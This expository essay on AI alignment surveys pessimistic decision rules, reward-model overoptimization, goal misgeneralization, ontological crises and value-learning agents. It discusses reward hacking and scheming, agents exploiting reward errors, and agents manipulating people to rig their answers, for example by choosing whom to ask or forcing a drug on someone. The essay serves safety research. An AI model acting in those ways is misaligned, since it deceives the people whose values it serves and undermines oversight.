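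Ben-Haim's info-gap analysis compares plans without using probabilities. The agent first decides the minimum result it needs, then picks the plan whose estimate could be furthest off, relative to its typical error, and still meet that minimum. Take the dam and the weir from the discussion of the five-deviation rule, with estimates of 10 and 3 and typical errors of 2 and 0.2. If the town needs a value of at least 2, the dam's estimate can be off by 4 times its typical error and the weir's by 5 times, so the agent picks the weir. If the town needs at least 2.5, the dam's estimate can be off by 3.75 times its typical error and the weir's by 2.5 times, so the agent picks the dam. The agent doesn't have to guess any odds, but it does have to know the size of its typical errors and the minimum result it needs.

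Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, still uses probabilities but lets the agent hold a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent chooses the plan whose lowest average score across the set is highest, as though an adversary, whom the theory's followers call Murphy, picked the distribution. Suppose the river agent knows only that the chance that residents want cheap power is between 0.3 and 0.7. With the scores used for the river vote, the dam's average is between 1.6 and 6.4, while the weir scores 3 whatever residents want. An agent that used the midpoint would value the dam at 4 and build it, but an infra-Bayesian agent would value it at 1.6 and build the weir.

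If the town then votes to approve the dam, an agent that updates both ends of its range by Bayes' rule moves them to 0.63 and 0.90. The dam is now worth at least 5.6, so even the pessimist builds it. Infra-Bayesianism uses a more complicated update rule, which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. The main attraction of infra-Bayesianism is that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The hypothesis can therefore be true even when the agent has no complete and correct model of its surroundings. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually require such a model.

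Dearnaley thinks Murphy is too hostile. He expects an agent with a wrong theory to act more or less at random, which pushes the world toward a disordered state that he pictures as a blasted wasteland. That is bad in a carefully built city, but it isn't the worst possible outcome. In a minefield, throwing grenades at random might even help by setting off some of the mines. In his version, Entropic-Bayesianism, uncertainty pulls the value of a plan toward the value of the wasteland instead of all the way to that of the worst conceivable outcome.

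This gives pessimism the independent justification it lacked. If most changes to a well-ordered world make it worse, then the hypotheses an agent has missed probably predict bad outcomes. The argument is plausible for random changes, but a capable agent with a wrong idea of what people value doesn't act at random. Hibbard's happiness machine would have made dolls very efficiently, and it's hard to say that a planet full of dolls is no worse than a wasteland. Dearnaley has also only sketched the idea, and it has no theorem comparable to those for other pessimistic agents.

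### A pessimist with a guarantee

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a pessimistic agent and proves results about its behavior. The agent starts with a large set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models. For example, if four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first three.

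Such an agent would be reluctant to try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, possibly a human. At every step, the agent estimates how well the mentor would do in its place. It hands the decision to the mentor when that estimate is sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case, or when every option might earn no reward.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. With high probability, the agent will never be the one to cause such an event for the first time, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to know what the event is, or be able to describe it. The probability is at least:

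1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability the agent gives to the true model of the world, and c is the prior probability of a pessimistic copy of that model, divided by w. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs, so no observation before then can favor the true model. After the event, the copy predicts zero reward forever. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and the agent's worst-case estimate is that causing the event leads to zero reward from then on. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the designers need a β of 0.9999999 to be 99 percent sure.

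Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time. By contrast, Gaskett found in a 2003 experiment, which they cite, that assuming the very worst did more harm than good.

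The agent has serious drawbacks. It can be run only with a very simple set of models. The proofs establish what happens in the long run but not how long that takes, and the mentor may make many of the decisions in the meantime. The guarantee also applies to a first cure as much as to a first disaster, which is a problem for an agent whose job is to invent things.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea to build a safety check. When an AI proposes an action, a separate system searches for a hypothesis that is still plausible and predicts a high chance of harm. With high probability, that prediction is an upper bound on the real chance of harm, so the system can block the action if the bound is too high. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 and put the chance of harm at 0.1, 2 and 30 percent.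 The average is about 2 percent, but if all three count as plausible, the check uses 30 percent. Unlike the pessimistic agent, the check needs someone to specify what counts as harm.

Both guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list. They still protect an agent whose prior gives that hypothesis too little weight, as long as it gives it some. Cohen and Hutter can safely assume the list is complete enough because they include every model a computer could simulate, but including them all makes the calculation impossible. A real agent will have a short list, so the guarantees won't cover dangers that its hypotheses leave out.

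### When the errors have heavy tails

Subtracting a few standard deviations makes sense if very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that a tenth of the agent's estimates are too high by more than 10, a hundredth by more than 100, and so on. The highest of a million estimates will then typically be around a million, nearly all of it error, and the plan with that estimate will be no better than average. An agent that assumed normal errors might halve the estimate or subtract 5, and neither would help. If it knew how its errors were distributed, it could use Bayes' rule and would distrust any enormous estimate, so here too the problem comes from a wrong assumption about the errors.

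A version of this problem affects the training of language models. Developers usually learn a reward from people's ratings and train the model to earn more of it, while penalizing it for moving away from its original behavior. They measure this movement by KL divergence, which grows as the model's output probabilities shift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty works if errors in the learned reward have light tails, meaning that large errors are very rare. In that case, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as developers relax the penalty. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

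For example, suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a billion. A trained model that gives this answer once in a thousand times has raised its average reward by about a million. Its behavior is otherwise unchanged, so its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in actual reward models and found results consistent with light tails, which is good news for current training. They warn that future rewards may have heavy tails, which are common in the real world.

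Staying close to a trusted policy has another weakness, even if the reward has light tails, because developers have only a model that predicts the policy, not the policy itself. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) study this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A good Bayesian predictor is uncertain about what a trusted person would do in a situation missing from its data, so it gives some probability to many simple behaviors, including ones the person would never choose. An agent that reaches such a situation can then adopt one of those behaviors with little increase in KL divergence. A value learner is supposed to have this kind of uncertainty, but here it weakens the constraint. Cohen et al. propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", but only as theory.

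### Do ensembles help?

An ensemble of reward models is the closest thing to pessimism that developers can easily use. Coste and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger reward model to stand in for real human preferences, so that they could detect overoptimization, where a policy's score stops tracking those preferences. They optimized policies for either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. When the policy generated many answers and kept the best, this practically eliminated overoptimization, even after they had mislabeled a quarter of the training data. With reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

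*Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) is less encouraging. Ensembles worked better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the later training on ratings. Even then, policies exploited errors that every member shared, which a penalty for disagreement can't catch. Coste and colleagues used a reward model as their stand-in for human preferences, so their success may look more complete than it would be with people.

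More recent work applies pessimism when a model chooses among its own answers. Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that picking the highest-scoring answer eventually gives worse results as the number of candidates grows, because it selects answers that the reward model overrates. Their pessimistic alternative accepts answers more cautiously and doesn't get worse with more candidates. Designers still have to choose how cautious to make it, and the best setting depends on how wrong the reward model is.

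## Situations where models of the world or of values stop holding

A model's accuracy depends on the conditions in which it is used. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-liter tank, it predicts a pressure within half a percent of the value from the more detailed van der Waals equation. For the same gas at the same temperature in a tenth of a liter, the ideal law predicts about 246 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation predicts about 70, which is much more accurate. Nothing in PV = nRT shows where it stops being accurate. A chemist can tell because she also knows that molecules take up room and attract each other.

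Dearnaley points out that all of science is layered like this. String theory may or may not describe everything, but it allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions of physics, and working out the consequences of even one is hard. The Standard Model covers the known particles, and in 2008 physicists used supercomputers to calculate the mass of a proton from it to within a few percent, which Dearnaley says nobody can do in practice. But the same approach is far out of reach for a large nucleus, let alone a protein. So nuclear physicists, chemists, biologists and psychologists each use coarser models that work only within limits. A model of what people want belongs near the top layer, where the models are coarsest.

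### When the physics is clear and the verdict is not

Dearnaley wants an agent to act only where it can trust both its physical models and its models of people. If the agent is 99 percent sure that its physical models hold and 60 percent sure that its models of people do, it can't be more than 60 percent sure that both hold, however much its physical models improve.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent that can do science to help people with traumatic memories, and the agent invents a pill that removes the distress from one chosen memory. Patients still know what happened but no longer feel anything about it. After large trials, the agent can predict the pill's effects on the brain very accurately, but it is less sure whether people will be glad of the pill. They may mainly want relief from distress, or they may want feelings that fit what has happened to them.

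| Case | Score if people want relief | Score if people want fitting feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy that eases the distress | 5 | 5 |
| Head injury that leaves someone distressed and confused | −8 | −8 |
| The pill | 8 | −6 |

The familiar cases score the same under both hypotheses, so people's verdicts on them don't change the odds. More trials of the pill's chemistry won't change the odds either. At even odds, the pill averages 1 and therapy 5, so the agent recommends therapy. If therapy has already failed a patient, the alternative to the pill may be no treatment, which scores 0. An agent that averages would then offer the pill, while a pessimistic one would withhold it.

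Real experience is a little more informative than this table. Few mourners would want to feel nothing at a parent's funeral, which suggests that it matters whether feelings fit the situation. But it isn't obvious how far this applies to a crash survivor with nightmares.

### Unfamiliar combinations and concepts that split

Sometimes every feature of a situation is familiar and only the combination is new. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, gives the example of a system that has to decide whether a picture of some novel arrangement of sausage and bread shows a hot dog. Such cases are common, because just 20 yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. An agent that scores each feature separately and adds up the scores will go wrong when the features interact. For example, people approve of relieving distress and of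 victims testifying in court, but they might object to a pill that removes all emotion from a victim's testimony to a jury about an assault. The agent can often predict such an objection if it knows why people value each part.

A harder problem arises when features that always occurred together stop doing so. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. His slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. When Yugoslavia broke up a few years later, such a man might have had to choose between loyalties that had seemed to him like one. His earlier statements would not necessarily show which he would choose.

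The same slides use a toy example in which objects come in two kinds. "Rubes" are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium, and "bleggs" are blue, furred eggs that glow and contain vanadium. Suppose an agent earns a point for each rube it finds. In the formula below, each feature counts as 1 if an object has it and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1:

score = w₁ × red + w₂ × smooth + w₃ × cube + w₄ × dark + w₅ × palladium

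Every rube scores 1 and every blegg scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the agent can't learn the weights from ordinary rubes and bleggs, however many it sees. Then it finds a red, dark, furred egg with vanadium in it. The egg scores w₁ + w₄, which is 1 if only color matters, 0 if only shape matters, and 0.4 if all five features matter equally.

According to Armstrong, a new situation is a problem for the agent only when plausible readings of the old verdicts give different answers for it. If they all give the same answer, the agent can go ahead.

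When more than one goal fits the training reward, a neural network can settle on one without any signal to its designers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward was correct but did not distinguish color from shape, so the network's own tendencies determined which one the agent followed. If the designers had wanted lines, this would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

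### When a new theory drops what people valued

When a model of the world changes, an old concept may split into several new ones or have no counterpart at all. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its physics with quantum theory, which has no clearly defined atoms at its base. An ontology is the set of things and states that exist according to a model. The agent has an ontological crisis because its goal refers to things that its new ontology may not contain.

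De Blanc's method translates the agent's old goal into the new theory. It applies to models with a finite number of states, in which the agent's actions and sensor readings are the same before and after the change. Defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, as AIXI does, would also avoid the crisis, because the possible reports stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

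The method needs a translation φ, which gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and a second translation in the other direction. To test the pair, one takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. It should match what the new model predicts directly. The same test has to work starting from the old model, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc adds up all the mismatches, measured by KL divergence, and searches for the translations with the smallest total. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states t that it might correspond to:

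U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore wanted to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

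This case was easy because the agent can see when it is at the end. If its goal had been the third position of the old corridor, the fourth position of the new one would be worth 1 and the third about 0.5. Its designer may or may not have wanted that.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. Another weakness is that it matches states by how they behave and ignores what people call them. An original painting and a perfect copy may behave identically in every test the agent can run, so the method could swap them without penalty, even though the difference would matter a great deal to the owner.

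The method also starts from an ontology that a programmer wrote and understands, whereas modern systems learn their own. A commenter on the December 2025 post *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* complains that mathematical work on AI motivation usually skips the problem of finding which learned variables correspond to our concepts.

Dearnaley thinks an agent that can't cope with a change of theory can't do science reliably, and he is right about prediction. But while scientists can drop a concept that no longer helps them predict, as chemists dropped phlogiston, an agent's goal may depend on such a concept. *Value generalisation 2* (2026), a forum post, points out that an AI might predict the world perfectly well from atoms alone, with no concept of a human or of money, and that nobody would want it to drop humans from its values as well. So an agent could adopt a new theory that improves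 its predictions and have no idea how to apply its goal.

### A coin that moved

Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept sensibly to new situations. The clearest experiments use CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

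Varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese was placed over quite a large area. Designers also have to know in advance which features to vary, and nobody could have trained an agent on varied cases of the memory pill before somebody thought of such a pill.

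Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without such examples in the video game *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward there. An algorithm compared what the agent saw in the new levels with the situations that had and hadn't earned rewards in training, and produced two candidate goals, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. Another agent trained on a single goal, which a person selected by choosing which of two images showed success.

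| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| One human choice between two images | 71.70% |

Standard training beat mindless running by less than 4 points, and a single human choice raised that margin to 16. That is impressive for so little feedback, but the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result. The best agent reached the coin in only 71.70 percent of levels, and it's hard to judge that score because the paper doesn't report one for an agent trained with the true reward on those levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covers only one game.

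The person in the experiment could answer at once because she already knew that she wanted the coin, but with the memory pill, many people wouldn't know which image to pick. The prudent agent in the experiment could often satisfy both possible goals by collecting the coin and then running to the end. But no way of using the pill satisfies both hypotheses about what patients want, so a prudent agent would stay with therapy.

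### Whether caution forbids invention

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modeled on the brain, argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a reward function learned from examples people have labeled will give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and that an agent in training will find and exploit them. Penalizing unfamiliar inputs might prevent this, but Byrnes objects that it would also prevent the agent from coming up with new ideas, and science and engineering exist largely to produce things that nobody has seen before.

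Dearnaley replied that the penalty should depend on the agent's uncertainty about a plan's value, which further study can reduce. Under his rule of subtracting five standard deviations, a plan with an average value of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 counts as −4. If a small study leaves the average unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, the plan counts as 3.5. The agent therefore has to judge how much learning more would be worth, as well as whether to act now. Research also widens the region that the agent can trust. In his example, an agent that has never seen lava can notice that it glows and gives off heat like a fire, keep its distance, and throw in a twig to see what happens.

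This answers Byrnes for inventions that work in a new way but do something ordinary. A battery with a new chemistry still only stores electricity, and people have settled opinions about cheap power and fires. It works less well for the memory pill, where laboratory research can't reduce the uncertainty that matters. Armstrong distinguishes between preferences that people have but haven't spelled out and preferences that they don't yet have. Asking people helps with the first kind. With the second, the standard deviation stays large until they make up their minds, and the agent has to wait or decide for them.

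Byrnes describes a similar conflict in an agent's training in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a post from August 2025. If training keeps adjusting the agent's desires to fit the reward function, they will also come to fit the function's mistakes. For example, the agent might learn to get positive feedback from people by kidnapping their families. If training stops adjusting the desires, the agent has to apply old desires to ideas it acquires later, and may face an ontological crisis. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

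He does suggest how people manage part of it. He would refuse to let a supernatural being vaporize a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody found out. In his theory, people learn compassion from others who are physically present, and that learning pauses when nobody is there. People can therefore feel compassion for distant aliens without learning from their absence to stop caring. This is still a theory about the brain, and nobody has shown that engineers could copy the mechanism.

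### Whether an agent can find its own limits

An agent can be cautious near the limits of a model only if it recognizes them. Dearnaley acknowledges that the stated limits can also be wrong. One can almost always invent a contrived theory in which a well-tested model fails in some narrow, untested case, and he says that often the only defense is to prefer simpler theories. That works fairly well for models of gases, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity is little help in determining what someone values.

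The agent's own error bars don't fully solve this, because they usually come from the same models. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) warns against relying on decisions that are optimal only inside an imperfect simulation, and recommends estimating real-world quantities and being open about the uncertainty. This is easier for a weir, where a gauge shows the error, than for a pill whose critics and supporters disagree about what would count as an error.

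An agent can update correctly without noticing that its concepts have changed. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after any observation. In Armstrong's approach, the agent also looks for goals that fit all the old verdicts but give different verdicts on the new case. This check can catch a split concept and ignore harmless novelty, but only if the agent thinks of the right alternatives. For example, a classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to use color alone. It will then label a white cat a dog, and because it has no alternative rule to compare, it won't detect that the case is ambiguous.

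*Value generalisation 2* argues that current language models are good at discussing moral concepts but poor at noticing when a description doesn't fit. Its author supports this with an anecdote. In an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. The author gave Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, a disguised version that described the chicken as a small, pale, stupid fellow. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. It even pointed out the resemblance to the old story and recommended using a chicken instead, without suggesting that the fellow might be one.

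One anecdote is weak evidence, and a commenter fairly objected that the model had only a few words to work from, whereas the people watching Diogenes could see the bird. But an agent that learns about patients from written reports would be in much the same position. It would depend on whoever wrote the reports to mention the feature that matters.

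## Experiments, questions and influence over the answer

An agent that doesn't trust written reports can gather its own evidence by questioning patients or running a trial. But its actions then determine what evidence it gets, and sometimes they also change the answer.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it gets an answer before it decides:

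value of information = average score of the best plan after each possible answer − score of the best plan now

Therapy has already failed one patient, so the choice is between the memory pill and no treatment. If she is equally likely to want relief or fitting feelings, the pill averages 1 and no treatment scores 0. The agent could also make a version of the pill that wears off after a week, then ask her what she thought of it. If her answer is right 80 percent of the time, her approval raises the permanent pill's average to 5.2. Her disapproval lowers it to −3.2, and the agent then leaves her untreated at 0. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 2.6 and the information is worth 1.6. If running the trial lowers the score by 0.5, the agent expects 2.1, which is better than prescribing the pill now or withholding it.

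A less reliable answer could be worth nothing. If her answer were right only 55 percent of the time, the pill's value would still average 0.3 after she disapproved, so the agent would prescribe it whatever she said.

A trial's downsides are also uncertain, and they can depend on the hypotheses the trial is meant to test. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the temporary pill never wears off and removes all of the patient's feelings, which the agent scores at −40. That lowers the trial's average score by 2, so the trial is no longer worth running. An agent that assessed the downsides only under its favorite hypothesis would miss this. Dearnaley therefore wants them counted under every hypothesis that is still plausible. An averaging agent weights each downside by its probability, while a pessimistic one might refuse the trial because of a single bad case. Both have reason to look for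 a test that would do little harm even if the pill turned out to be permanent, perhaps on brain tissue in a dish. They should also expect the most attractive of a thousand possible experiments to be riskier than it looks, because the optimizer's curse applies to experiments too.

### Why trial and error can be fatal

Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which works in a video game because a dead character comes back. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that much of the field assumes an environment in which an agent can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

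They then prove a theorem about what can happen without that assumption. It applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, they eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. This is a weak requirement, since an agent stuck in a pit only has to do as well as possible inside the pit. Yet for any event, such as the poisoning of a river or the agent's own destruction, with probability 1 either the event will happen or the agent will lose the ability to cause it. In the case of its own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

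The proof depends on what the agent can't rule out. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff-like thing ten times and means never to do so again. In some computable environment, everything so far would have looked exactly the same, but the eleventh jump would bring the highest possible reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every environment can't ignore that one, so it has to jump again, and the same reasoning applies after the eleventh jump and every later one. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. (The theorem assumes that the real world offers no route to near-perfect reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.)

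Cohen and colleagues observe that AIXI can choose not to explore an action that might pay more. One of the three researchers made the same choice as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough but never tried it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal. In their example for AIXI, one action always pays 0.5 and another might start paying 1 at some unknown time, or never. The second action is worth trying at the start. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay drops to about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the guaranteed 0.5, so the agent never tries it again.

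Dearnaley responds to worries about exploration by arguing that a scientist doesn't sample blindly. He objects to models that treat the world as a row of slot machines, where an agent can learn what a lever pays only by pulling it. An agent that treated lava this way would jump in several times to get a large enough sample, instead of reasoning from what it knows about fire and testing the lava with a twig.

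That is how a sensible agent should behave, but the theorem still applies to an agent with this guarantee, however cleverly it reasons. Dearnaley's scientist survives because it gives up the guarantee. It decides from analogy that the eleventh jump is very unlikely to lead to paradise, and accepts that it will never know for sure. Its safety depends on how good its analogies are. Lava looks dangerous to anyone who has seen a fire, but a pill that dulls one memory could resemble a painkiller, a head injury or ordinary forgetting, and each comparison leads to a different verdict.

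Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, has long-run guarantees similar to those of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, and it hands decisions to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from what she does. They argue that a mentor's veto might not make it safe for the agent to explore, since she may avoid a dangerous course of action only because it is complicated and unfamiliar to her, and may not recognize the danger if the agent proposes it. This is a good reason to have the mentor explore, but her exploration doesn't help much with inventions she would never have thought of.

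### Reasons not to ask

An agent that already has some values while it learns others may prefer certain answers and manipulate people into giving them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. An agent that learns by asking could question people when they are tired, or choose the wording that gets the reply it wants. It could also choose which cases to ask about. For example, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person and to pushing somebody in front of the train, although the cases are formally similar. An agent that wanted a particular general rule could ask only about the case more likely to support it.

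Armstrong's main example comes from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two moral theories. Under one, it should bake cakes, and under the other, it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which theory is right before it acts.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which have an average value of 1.5 because it sees a 50% chance that deaths are good. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. A badly designed agent judges both outcomes by its present uncertain values, so the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5. Asking then averages 1, and the agent doesn't ask. This is a mistake because the agent will have corrected those values by the time it acts. Judged by the values it will have learned, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths 3 in the cases where it chooses them, so asking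 averages 2 and the agent asks.

A subtler problem is that the agent can avoid asking a question because it already knows the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, three deaths still score 1.5, because its values stay split evenly between cake and death.

Armstrong's solution is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it now gives to each utility function must equal the average probability it expects to give that function later. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" must therefore already value cake. This is the martingale property again, applied to values.

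The simple form of the rule isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects to hear that the harder one is the right choice. Cake and death each still have a 0.5 probability of being right, so the agent satisfies the rule, yet listening would reduce its expected score from 1.5 to 1. The rule therefore also has to hold given any fact, such as cake being the easier one to make. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, which would seek information about values only to make better decisions. If designers gave it a bonus for learning its values, it might avoid people who could make it less certain of them.

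He also describes an agent that receives compensation whenever its values change, so that it has no reason to seek or resist the change. However, this agent would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its current values.

### A child who chooses whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two tests for these problems. It defines a learning process as one that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on everything the agent has done and observed. The process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is *influenceable* if its results can't be explained as beliefs about something fixed independently of the agent's actions. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable ones aren't riggable.

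Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The banker goal is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor goal gives 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin flip, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process isn't riggable. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice decides the answer whenever the parents would disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick the career by picking which parent to ask.

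Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point, whichever goal is right.

| Choice | Score under the banker's goal | Score under the doctor's goal | Goal the child adopts | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse by 1 under both goals, so it is a sure loss. The child asks her anyway, because it compares 9 under one goal with 1 under the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. For any riggable process, some way of swapping the reward functions around would make the agent accept one.

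They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with the parents, some money and a stethoscope. When the mother was certain to say "banker", a riggable agent walked over to ask her before taking the money, and scored 9.5. An agent that could act on what she would have said went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent asked neither, stayed 50% sure that it should be a banker, and took the money, which it valued at 4.9. By the doctor's goal, which was the right one, it scored −0.1, while the other agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

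Making a process unriggable doesn't prevent all manipulation. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win with that color. Before the flip, it can reverse the goal so that it earns its reward by losing. The goal is still equally likely to be a white victory or a black victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

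The proposed repair resembles Bostrom's sealed envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever reward people *will* write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximize what they *would have* written if nobody had turned it on, it gains nothing by writing its own message, because that message is no evidence of what they would have written. The same construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. However, Armstrong and colleagues caution that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to work out a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as "a parent".

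### If the values are already there

Paul Christiano thought this problem mostly came from an odd choice of model. In the comments on *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), he pointed out that Bayesian value learners usually treat a person's values as fixed before the agent does anything. What she says is evidence of those values and can't change them. He couldn't construct any agent of this kind that would manipulate her answers to suit itself. If the agent knows it can make her say she likes death, it won't treat her saying so as evidence, and if it doesn't know this, it has no reason to try.

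Armstrong replied that this arrangement is hard to achieve and that a bad model of human error can spoil it. Suppose someone points a gun at a woman and orders her to say she is perfectly happy. A sensible model implies that she is lying, but one that assumes people are always rational implies that she enjoys having a gun pointed at her.

Jessica Taylor defended Christiano's side with a numerical example. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a woman likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5 to her, and a 60 percent chance that she dislikes it, which would make a dose worth −5. The AI also believes that she reports her taste correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not it has drugged her. The expected value of a dose is −1, and drugging her wouldn't make her answer more informative, so the AI doesn't do it. Armstrong replied that he was allowing the AI to predict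 what heroin does to people. The AI might then decide that she dislikes heroin in general but likes it when somebody has forced it on her. In that case, it could have a reason to force heroin on her even if her values were fixed from the start.

Christiano is right about an agent that tries to discover an existing preference and understands how its own actions affect the evidence. The difficulty comes when people's values actually change, which an agent's inventions could cause. Suppose the memory pill also weakens people's wish for fitting feelings, so that 90 percent of patients sincerely approve of it afterwards. An agent that serves the values patients had beforehand learns nothing from this approval, because the pill would have produced it whatever those values were. At even odds, the agent still gives the pill an average score of 1, so it chooses therapy, which scores 5, when therapy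 is available. An agent that serves the values patients have afterwards scores the pill at 6.6 and prescribes it.

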